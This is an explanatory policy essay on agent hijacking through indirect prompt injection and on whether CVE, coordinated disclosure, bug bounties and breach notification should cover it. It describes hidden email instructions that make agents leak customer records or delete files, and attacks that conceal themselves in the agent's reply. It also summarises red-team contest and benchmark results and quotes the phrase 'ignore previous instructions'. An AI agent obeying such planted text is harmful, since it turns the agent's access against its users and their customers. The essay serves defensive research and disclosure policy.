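# Should security incident reporting cover the hijacking of AI agents?

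## Agent hijacking and the four ways security problems are reported

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as sending email or running code. To do its work, it has to read text written by strangers, including incoming mail, web pages, shared documents and other people's code. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent carries them out, although neither its user nor the organisation running it wanted it to.

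Companies and governments have four long-established ways of reporting security problems. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the maker of a product about a flaw privately before publishing it. The CVE catalogue is a public list of known flaws. Bug bounties pay people for finding flaws, and breach notification laws require organisations to disclose leaks of personal data. All four developed around ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty code. Newer cybersecurity and AI laws add further duties. Whether any of these rules cover hijacking, and whether they should, depends a good deal on how a hijacking works.

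### How a hijacking works

Suppose a retailerKeeps an AI agent in charge of its customer service inbox, where it can search past orders, open files and send replies. Someone emails a question about a late parcel and adds instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up other customers' orders and forward them to an outside address.

The agent opens the email as it would any other. Its makers have given it standing instructions, such as to be polite, check the order and answer the question. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, combines the email with those instructions and passes both to the model as one input. Current agents generally work this way, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

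The model then produces its response by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from all the text so far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that nothing in this calculation reliably marks the makers' sentences as commands and the customer's as data. The paper contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never runs the data as a command. Developers of agents can make an attack harder by training a model to favour its operator's instructions or by wrapping outside text in markers, but neither method creates a real boundary between commands and data. A filter that blocks phrases like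 "ignore previous instructions" is even less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording the demand.

Some authorities are more optimistic about fixes. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a widely used catalogue of software flaws, rates cleaning untrusted input as a highly effective defence. Cleaning works when valid input has a fixed format, as in the entry's example, where a program expects two catalogue numbers and can reject anything else. But a customer service agent has to read free text, and no format distinguishes a sincere complaint from a malicious one. This matters for reporting because several established regimes assume that a report leads to a fix.

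Last, the agent looks up the orders and sends the email using the access the retailer gave it. The attacker has not stolen a password or installed malware, and the agent is allowed to take each individual step. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it has privileges that the attacker lacks and the attacker gets it to use them on his behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that designers should concentrate on limiting the damage. At worst, the attacker could then do anything the agent's tools allow. CAISI gave test agents planted instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, to download and run a program from an untrusted address, and to write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agents complied often enough to worry the testers.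 An attacker could do much less with an agent that can only draft replies for a person to check.

Agent hijacking is a type of prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. In a direct injection, the attacker types the prompt. MITRE gives the example of a user who enters a catalogue number followed by a demand for a pirate's poem about a parrot, and gets the poem. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that it will later process. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. A hijacking is an indirect injection that makes an agent take unwanted actions. The difference affects who can report an incident, because someone who injects a prompt directly knows what he did, while the user of a hijacked agent may never have seen the text that caused the hijacking.

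Agents also do damage when no attacker is involved. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended system changes and left the machine unusable. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists attacks through hostile data separately from harm caused by uncompromised models, such as those that satisfy the letter of a goal but miss its purpose. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper that draws on 23 experts, similarly distinguish security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the system.

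The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply. A folder of deleted contracts looks the same whether a planted email or a muddled instruction led to the deletion, and an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read to tell which it was. Public reports rarely include that record. Ezell and colleagues complain that existing databases leave out such material, including an agent's browsing history and written reasoning, because it may be sensitive.

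### Flaws, exploits and incidents

Security specialists distinguish between four terms, and the reporting regimes depend on these distinctions. A weakness is a general type of flaw. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. (MITRE is an American non-profit organisation, and CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is its catalogue of weaknesses.) A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product that an attacker can exploit, damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that someone sees data they shouldn't, changes it, or stops others from using it.

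So the mixing of instructions with outside text is a weakness, found in a great many products, and one company's email agent has a vulnerability if a planted email can make it forward customer records. For hijacking, even the identity of the weakness is a little unsettled. MITRE warns that an indirect injection may result from the product's use of a third-party source it should never have trusted, which is a different root cause from the one its prompt injection entry describes.

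An exploit is whatever takes advantage of the vulnerability. In ordinary software it is usually code or a deliberately malformed file, but in a hijacking it can be a paragraph of English.

An incident is an event that has happened to a real party, as opposed to a flaw that someone could exploit. The official American definition is slightly broader. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, uses the definition in a federal statute, under which an incident "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system without lawful authority, or violates or imminently threatens to violate security policy. The word "imminently" means the definition can cover near misses. That could matter for agents, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the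 wording right, as David C points out, and the failed tries may show up in the logs first. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many AI rules borrow, calls an event that causes harm an AI incident and one that could plausibly lead to harm an AI hazard. Ezell and colleagues adopt these terms.

The useful distinction for hijackings is between demonstrated ones, which researchers have shown to work, and realised ones, in which a real party suffers a consequence. Most of the public record consists of demonstrations. Pustozerova and colleagues find a large academic literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented attacks in the field, which they attribute to criminals' preference for cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. This explanation is reasonable, but the studies behind it date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, and concern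 sophisticated attacks tuned to a particular model. Planting an email to hijack an agent costs about as little as phishing. Realised hijackings may also go unrecorded because nobody is required to record them.

### Four established regimes

Coordinated disclosure goes back to 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disabled much of the early internet. CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability reports ever since, according to its *Why We Wrote This Guide*. The finder reports the vulnerability to the supplier, sometimes through a go-between such as CERT/CC, and the two agree on a publication date that gives the supplier time to produce a fix. People used to call this "responsible disclosure". The aim, according to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, is to balance the public's right to know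 about a flaw against the danger of telling attackers before anyone has dealt with it. Finding a vulnerability is enough to start the process, even if nobody has been harmed.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. The guidance tells suppliers to publish a policy, answer researchers within a set time, such as two or three business days, and promise not to sue those who act in good faith. It also says researchers should exploit a flaw only as far as they must to confirm it.

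All this assumes a supplier who can fix the problem, and CERT/CC has already handled AI flaws where that assumption fails. It once issued a notice that attackers could fool any image classifier or similar system trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It had no clear party to warn privately beforehand, because the inventors of gradient descent had no deployed product to repair and nobody had a list of the companies that did. Hijacking is easier to report privately because each agent has an identifiable seller, but the seller often didn't make the model.

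MITRE started the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list in 1999 to give each publicly disclosed vulnerability a single number. Before then, makers of security tools gave the same flaw different names, so a customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether the scanners had found one problem or two. A finder requests a number from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign numbers within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that number flaws in their own products, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, the first opportunity to assign. Participation is voluntary and international. A report begins with a product vulnerability that somebody has publicly disclosed or is about to disclose. The resulting CVE record describes the flaw and the affected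 product, and anyone can read it for free. It does not list victims, and a flaw can have a CVE number even if nobody has used it in an attack.

A bug bounty pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, whereas a disclosure policy tells them how to report. Netscape ran the first well-known bounty in 1995, offering rewards for flaws in a test version of its web browser. The payment is meant to get skilled outsiders to look for vulnerabilities and report them to the supplier, when they might otherwise not bother or might sell them elsewhere. Reports go to the supplier or to an outside firm that runs the programme for it. Security Magazine says bounties pay for "valid and impactful findings", and the supplier decides in advance what counts as one. A researcher who finds a real flaw outside the published terms may get thanks but no money, and may not look there next time. CISA warns suppliers to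 check that a bounty programme doesn't stop researchers from disclosing what they find, for example through a non-disclosure agreement.

Breach notification is a legal duty triggered by the exposure of personal data and, under some laws, by its loss or alteration. How this happens hardly matters, so a laptop left on a train can qualify. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited does not trigger the duty, however severe it is. The types of data covered and the level of risk required vary from law to law. The organisation responsible for the data reports to an authority, to the people affected, or to both, depending on the law. A supplier that handles the data on its behalf generally has to alert that organisation. These laws exist so that people can protect themselves by changing passwords or watching their bank statements, and so that regulators hear of failures that companies would rather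 keep quiet. California passed the first American state law of this type in 2002, and it took effect the next year. Every other state has since followed, and the European Union has had a general duty under its data protection regulation since 2018.

### The retailer's email agent

The retailer introduced at the start and the details below are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. A supplier sells the email agent, which runs on a language model from another company, the model developer. The retailer, as the deployer, connects the agent to the inbox, the customer database and a shared drive, and decides what it may do there. Another 300 firms use the same product.

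In the demonstrated case, a researcher buys a copy of the agent, sets it up with made-up customers and shows that a planted email can hijack it, without harming anyone. The researcher knows exactly what the email said and how often it worked, but the retailer and the other 300 firms won't find out about the problem unless somebody tells them.

In the leak case, an attacker sends such an email to the retailer, and the agent sends out the names, addresses and order histories of 4,000 customers. The retailer may learn of the leak from a strange message in the sent folder or from an angry customer. It can see that the data was sent out, but it may not know that the attacker's email caused the leak, and it can't fix the supplier's scaffolding or the model.

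In the damage case, the attacker's email makes the agent delete the retailer's contracts with its suppliers. The contracts contain no personal data, but losing them could cost the retailer far more than the leak would, because it would have no paperwork to settle disputes over deliveries. The other 300 firms are still running the same agent, and a similar email might work on them too.

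## What experiments show about repeating and fixing a hijacking

A supplier that receives an ordinary vulnerability report tries to reproduce the flaw, works out which versions of the product have it and releases a fixed version. This routine works because the same input to the same code nearly always gives the same result. Language models are less predictable, so an agent might forward the customer records the first time it reads a planted email and only answer the question about the late parcel the second time. A researcher who hijacked a test copy of the retailer's agent could therefore send the supplier the exact email, and the supplier could fail to reproduce the hijacking.

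### How researchers measure hijacking

Two test suites from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, set the pattern for later work. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, gives an agent a harmless job in one of four simulated settings (an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank). The testers plant a second, malicious task in the data the agent has to read, and the agent counts as hijacked if it completes that task. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suite has 97 harmless tasks and 629 security cases, and that its checks inspect the state of the simulated world afterwards, so an agent that only talks about following the planted instruction doesn't count as hijacked. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, but they are simpler. Each one plants text in the result of a single simulated tool call, which leaves out the long chain of steps in real work.

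Both suites measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. That rate depends on the attacks as much as on the agent, as CAISI found in January 2025. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on the rest. The best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not tuned them for.

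Newer tests give agents more realistic work. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a command line and 40 long jobs, such as debugging and deploying software, and hid instructions in file names, configuration files and program output. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average is weak evidence about current products, because the models tested range from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is years old, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

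The largest samples of attacks devised by people come from public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the American and British AI institutes and several model developers. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models of 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing it, so a user who read only that reply would have had nothing to report.

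The contestants could read the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Gray Swan has rerun the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and a new public bounty covers production agent software. Since vulnerability reports describe products that are sold, the bounty's results should be closer to what those reports cover.

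### Running the same attack twice

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks word for word, including on models they had already worked against. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again, but many failed. Some of the original successes were probably luck, since contestants could try a wording repeatedly before submitting it.

A supplier that reruns a reported attack once and sees nothing has learned very little. If the attack works half the time, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 2% of the time, the supplier needs about 149 runs for a 95% chance. Testers can reproduce a hijacking as a success rate, but that rate means little without the number of runs used to measure it.

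CAISI measured how repeating an attack affects its chance of success. It used five malicious tasks, which ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with a single try and rose to 80% with 25 tries at each task.

### What a low success rate means over many tries

Suppose a planted email works 2% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

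Now suppose the supplier reached 2% by improving an agent that the email used to hijack 20% of the time. A single email is now a tenth as likely to succeed, but an attacker who sends 100 still has an 87% chance of at least one success, down from near certainty. Calling the new version "fixed" would mislead a retailer whose inbox accepts mail from anyone.

But real tries are not independent, and published figures show how far off the simple calculation can be. The most detailed come from Anthropic's system cards, which report test results for the models it releases. In the tests for Claude Opus 5's card (July 2026), Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, got 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded on 0.56% of its tries. If every try had independently had that chance, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the scenarios, but it did so in only 13. The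 same gap appears in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) and in the figures that VentureBeat took from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6. The predictions below assume that every try has the average chance of success.

| Test, without added safeguards | Success per try | Tries | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
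| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding (Anthropic) | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, July (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

The measured figure is lower every time because the successes cluster in certain scenarios. Hijacking works repeatedly in some and fails on all 200 tries in others. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every wording works one time in fifty, or that two wordings in a hundred always work and the rest never do. In the second case, resending a wording that failed achieves nothing, and an attacker who finds one that works succeeds every time.

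The calculation can also underestimate attackers, because it assumes they learn nothing from their failures. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from people studying one model and tailoring their attacks to it. In the Gray Swan contest, successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas. But Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, and that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking.

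Clustering changes how the risk is spread across the 301 firms that run the retailer's agent. An attacker who sends each firm one email with a 2% chance of working hijacks six agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, a handful of firms are hit. If all the copies respond alike, there is a 98% chance that no firm is hit and a 2% chance that every firm is. An early report would help most when every copy is vulnerable, because if the emails go out over several days, a warning from the first victim could spare most of the others.

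### Which version has the flaw

A vulnerability report normally names the affected product and versions. That list can become very long for attacks on agents, which often work on models from more than one company. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses in instruction-following that many models share. A researcher who breaks a robust model has probably found a problem that affects several other suppliers, which remain exposed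 if the researcher tells only the first.

A product's version number may be a poor guide to how easily it can be hijacked. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface. Settings also matter, and the same setting can have opposite effects in different environments. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with "thinking", meaning written reasoning before the model acts, on and off. In coding, thinking cut the success rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. In a web browser, the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

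The model named on a product isn't always the one that responds. Anthropic's safety filters redirect some of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and in Gray Swan's tests this happened in roughly half of the coding runs. The switch made no noticeable difference to robustness there, but anyone trying to reproduce a hijacking would need to know which model responded.

A customer also cannot assume that upgrading helps. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connectors (links to outside services), down from 0.998 for its predecessor. If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. A useful incident report would therefore have to record the model, scaffolding, settings and safeguards, any of which the supplier may change without the retailer noticing.

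### When a supplier can call the problem fixed

Models have become much harder to hijack. In the July results, Shade's success rate in coding fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. Anthropic stopped reporting an older benchmark, from the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), because Claude models had done so well on it for several releases. Its replacement draws on the newer Gray Swan contests. On the new benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single try and 1.0% of the time within 15 tries. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

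The attacks behind those low figures were mostly made for other models. Anthropic reports the contest benchmark only for models that the contestants did not target, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how well old attacks work on a new model, and a determined attacker might succeed much more often. In the coding test, Gray Swan likewise trains Shade on earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones.

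Scores also change when the attacks change. In July, attackers had a 2.0% chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 tries on the contest benchmark. In September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. On Shade's coding test, the rate for Opus 5 with thinking rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. Gray Swan had corrected an error in its earlier runs, but the error affected runs labelled "without thinking", so it doesn't explain this rise, though a stronger attacker might. Whatever the cause, the September figures would have cast doubt on a supplier's claim, based on the July figures, that its agent was fixed.

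Security researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows the defence and keeps rewriting the attack until it gets past. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested published defences against such attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite the work as evidence that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. Those defences had stopped the attacks their inventors tried, but this did not show that they would stop new ones.

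The best recent candidate for a fix is Anthropic's protection for browser agents, which combines probes that inspect incoming text for planted instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, at ten tries each. The Decoder called that a big deal, given that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It is a big improvement, but even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will do, zero out of 129 is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of scenarios. In September, Anthropic said it had first generated its browser attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, so the sample may not be fair.

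Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. If each missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But a text written to fool the probes might also fool the classifier, and then using both would be little better than using one.

Defences that are easier to add work less well. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on a set of attacks that succeeded 58.2% of the time. Outside filters designed for chat safety lowered that rate only to about 44%. Adding stricter instructions to the agent's prompt lowered it to 14.3%, but some models then did their legitimate work less well. All these measures make a hijacking less likely, and a supplier can honestly report the reduction, but none of them lets it name a version after which the attack no longer works.

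### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The supplier can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction and restrict what happens next. CAISI's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions one such measure, least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. The retailer's agent could have a database login that opens only the orders of the customer whose email it is answering. A planted email might still cause the model to request 4,000 other customers' records, but the database would reject the request every time.

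Nguyen and colleagues mention two other designs, plan-then-execute and context isolation. Under plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text. If the plan is to look up one order and reply to an email, an instruction in that email can't add a step that forwards files elsewhere. Under context isolation, the model that reads untrusted text has no access to the tools. One model could read the email and pass only an order number, in a fixed format that ordinary code can check, to a second model that looks up the order.

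Limits like these are ordinary software, so a tester can replace the model with a script that obeys every planted instruction and check whether the limit holds. The result will be the same on every run. The supplier can then say, for example, that version 2.3 lacked the limit and version 2.4 has it. This matters for the CVE catalogue because its rules take into account whether a flaw can be fixed independently of others.

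Agents also have ordinary coding errors, which a supplier can fix without making the model less susceptible to manipulation. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension waited for a user's click before running certain built-in tasks, but it never checked that the click was real. Another extension could forge one with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail. A supplier can fix this error by checking that the click came from the user.

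Design also has limits, as some of the contest attacks show. Gray Swan chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, planted text caused an email-sorting agent to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Least privilege doesn't help here, because an agent that sorts email has to be able to mark messages as read. Plan-then-execute suits the retailer's routine inquiries but not a job in which each step depends on the contents of the previous document. The more freedom a supplier's agent has, the more the supplier relies on the model's judgment, which it can't certify.

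In the retailer's case, a single report might therefore describe two problems. The supplier or the retailer can permanently fix the database login that gave access to every customer's orders. The model developer can reduce the model's tendency to follow the planted email, but somebody will have to measure that tendency again after each change.

### Looking for planted instructions on the open web

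Experiments measure what happens when an agent encounters an attack, but not how often agents encounter one. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. One way to look for such attacks is to scan public web pages for text addressed to AI agents, especially text that human visitors can't see. A scan can show where someone planted an instruction and what it was meant to achieve, and repeated scans can show whether such pages are becoming more common.

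A scan cannot show that any agent read the page or followed its instructions. The count will also include jokes, researchers' test pages and pages whose owners want a favourable AI summary, so someone has to judge intent. It will miss pages that a site serves only to agents, as well as attacks placed in shared documents or sent by email, like the one that emptied the retailer's customer database. To connect a planted page with a real hijacking, an investigator would need to get the logs of an agent that visited it from the firm that ran the agent.

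## What the CVE rules say about hijacking

The researcher who hijacked a test copy of the retailer's agent can request a CVE number without waiting for a real attack. Whether the agent gets one depends on the CVE Program's rules for CNAs, the organisations that assign the numbers. Version 4.2.0 of the rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, doesn't mention prompt injection, so a CNA has to apply general rules about software. In those rules, "must" is binding, "should" is a recommendation and "may" leaves the choice to the CNA. Most of the rules relevant to hijacking are recommendations, so two conscientious CNAs could reach opposite decisions on the same report.

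### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable flaws that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Hijacking fits this second part especially well. A model's tendency to obey planted text is a behaviour, even though nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The policy can be implicit too, since everyone understands that a retailer shouldn't send customers' orders to strangers, even if the retailer has never written that down.

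Several rules favor assigning a number. Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rule lists artificial intelligence as an example. A CNA therefore can't reject a report just because the product contains a language model. It could still cite a reason that applies to nearly all language models, such as the lack of a reliable fix, but rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning a number whether or not a fix exists.

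Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. There is no corresponding rule for when a supplier denies having one, which is sensible because many suppliers are CNAs for their own products. If a CNA has made an honest effort and still can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability, it should assign a CVE number under rule 4.4.3, so that people can at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such issues develops, the programme must consider changing its rules.

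A CNA should also publish and number a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires people other than the supplier to act or assess their risk. The email agent's flaw meets the second condition. The retailer and the other 300 firms running the agent could cut its access to their customer databases while the supplier works on the problem, but only if they hear about it.

### Missed attacks and missing limits

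Two recommendations weigh against assigning a CVE number. Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour with no security impact is not a vulnerability. The pirate's poem about a parrot has no such impact, but an email that makes an agent forward 4,000 customers' records clearly does. The email-sorting agent that hid an urgent message in the Gray Swan contest is a harder case. The attacker gained no access, but he changed data that he had no right to change, so a CNA could reasonably treat it as a loss of integrity.

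Rule 4.1.6 is a bigger obstacle. It advises CNAs against treating the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. A spam filter doesn't get a CVE number for letting one advert through, for example. The rule makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for implementations that contain a specific flaw. The August revision reworded the rule for clarity. It fits antivirus scanners most naturally, but it also fits the probes and classifiers that screen what agents read. A supplier could therefore answer almost any report of a hijacking by saying that the researcher got past defences that are inherently imperfect.

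That answer works against only some reports. When malware slips past a scanner and exploits a vulnerability in the operating system, the vulnerability gets a CVE number but the evasion doesn't. Similarly, rule 4.1.6 excludes a report that a certain wording gets past the email agent's filter. It doesn't exclude a report that anyone who can email the retailer can obtain every customer's orders, because that report describes a weakness in the system behind the filter.

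The exception for ineffective techniques may also help some researchers. A supplier whose only defence is a list of forbidden phrases is probably relying on an ineffective technique. But the rules don't specify how often a defence must fail to count as ineffective, so the defences of a model that resists 80% of attacks could be classed either way.

### One number for all injection, or one for each product

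If a CNA accepts that the email agent has a vulnerability, it has to decide whether the agent shares a CVE number with the many other products that pass outside text to a language model in much the same way. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification, as the email agent uses its model. Each known vulnerable implementation must get its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and one number must cover them all if there isn't. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate numbers.

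A single number suits a flaw in a shared design. In 2014, for example, researchers found a flaw in the design of SSL 3.0, an old encryption protocol, and one number covered every program that used it. Whether hijacking is similar depends on what a "secure way" of using a model means. If it means prompting the model so that it never follows planted text, nobody has found a way to do that, and the rule suggests one number for all injection. If it means building an agent so that planted text can't make it do serious harm, suppliers can already do this for many jobs by restricting permissions or isolating untrusted text. Each agent that lacks such limits would then need its own number.

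The second reading is more convincing. Rule 4.2.14 is about how one product uses another, and limits on the agent are part of how it uses the model. A database also runs whatever commands it receives, and programmers make it safe in the application that sends them. The rule for doubtful cases leads to the same result. A CNA that can't choose between the readings is unsure whether there is a secure way to use the model, so it should assign separate numbers.

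The first reading remains plausible for jobs such as sorting email, where the agent needs the same permission that an attacker would abuse. Even there, a universal number would be of little use, because its record would apply to practically every such agent on the market and might never list a fixed version.

Assigning one CVE number per product would still give the retailer and the other 300 firms a single record, because under rule 4.2.13 products that share vulnerable code share a number. Different agents that two suppliers build on the same model are harder to classify, because the rules don't make clear whether a model's weights (the values it learns in training) count as code. Here too, a CNA that is unsure should assign separate numbers.

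### Who gets to decide first

The programme gives one CNA, usually the supplier, "first refusal", meaning the first opportunity to assign a number. If the flaw is already public, that CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it declines, doesn't respond, or has announced in advance that it won't assign a number, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must judge for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. That CNA may be a "CNA of last resort", such as the one that MITRE runs for its part of the programme.

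For an unpublished flaw, the first-refusal rule sets no such deadline. If the supplier denies that a vulnerability exists, the researcher has to use the programme's dispute process. If the supplier admits the vulnerability but won't number it, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort. A researcher who faces a stubborn supplier may therefore get a quicker ruling by publishing first, which is an unfortunate incentive in a system that tries to give suppliers time. The August revision strengthens the researcher's position in one respect, by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request numbers without terms that restrict what is needed to assign and publish them. A CNA that fails to do so effectively gives up first refusal.

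First refusal gives AI developers a good deal of influence, because several are now CNAs. Google and Microsoft joined long before they sold AI agents. OpenAI (2025) describes itself as a CNA in its assignment policy of 20 November 2025. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, with a scope that covers the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. Amazon has assigned CVE IDs to flaws in its own agent tools. One of these flaws, listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE, let a crafted prompt bypass a request for human consent.

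OpenAI's policy shows how much discretion a supplier has. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to report them elsewhere. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection. A jailbreak usually gets a model to give its own user something forbidden, whereas a hijacking turns the agent against its user, so a hijacking that leaks data seems to meet the policy's general test of compromising confidentiality. OpenAI might still not assign it a number, because it generally numbers flaws in software that it distributes, including those that users must act on, and generally doesn't number problems on its own servers. It has numbered a conventional flaw in its Atlas browser that gave pages on OpenAI's website access to privileged browser functions, as NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* records.

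Separating server problems from the rest makes sense for ordinary software. If OpenAI fully fixes a problem on its server, its customers have nothing to install and little use for a CVE number. But customers of a hijackable agent can limit what it can access, even when the agent runs entirely on the supplier's servers. The CVE Program also has a tag for products that are only available as hosted services, so it expects some of them to get numbers. A CNA that refused a number solely because a product was in the cloud would break rule 4.2.3. OpenAI's use of "generally" allows for exceptions, and hijacking would be a good candidate.

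American and European officials want AI companies to play a larger part in the CVE programme. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA branch that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in it (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). In August, Government Executive (2026) reported that she thinks the programme's leadership may also need people with AI expertise.

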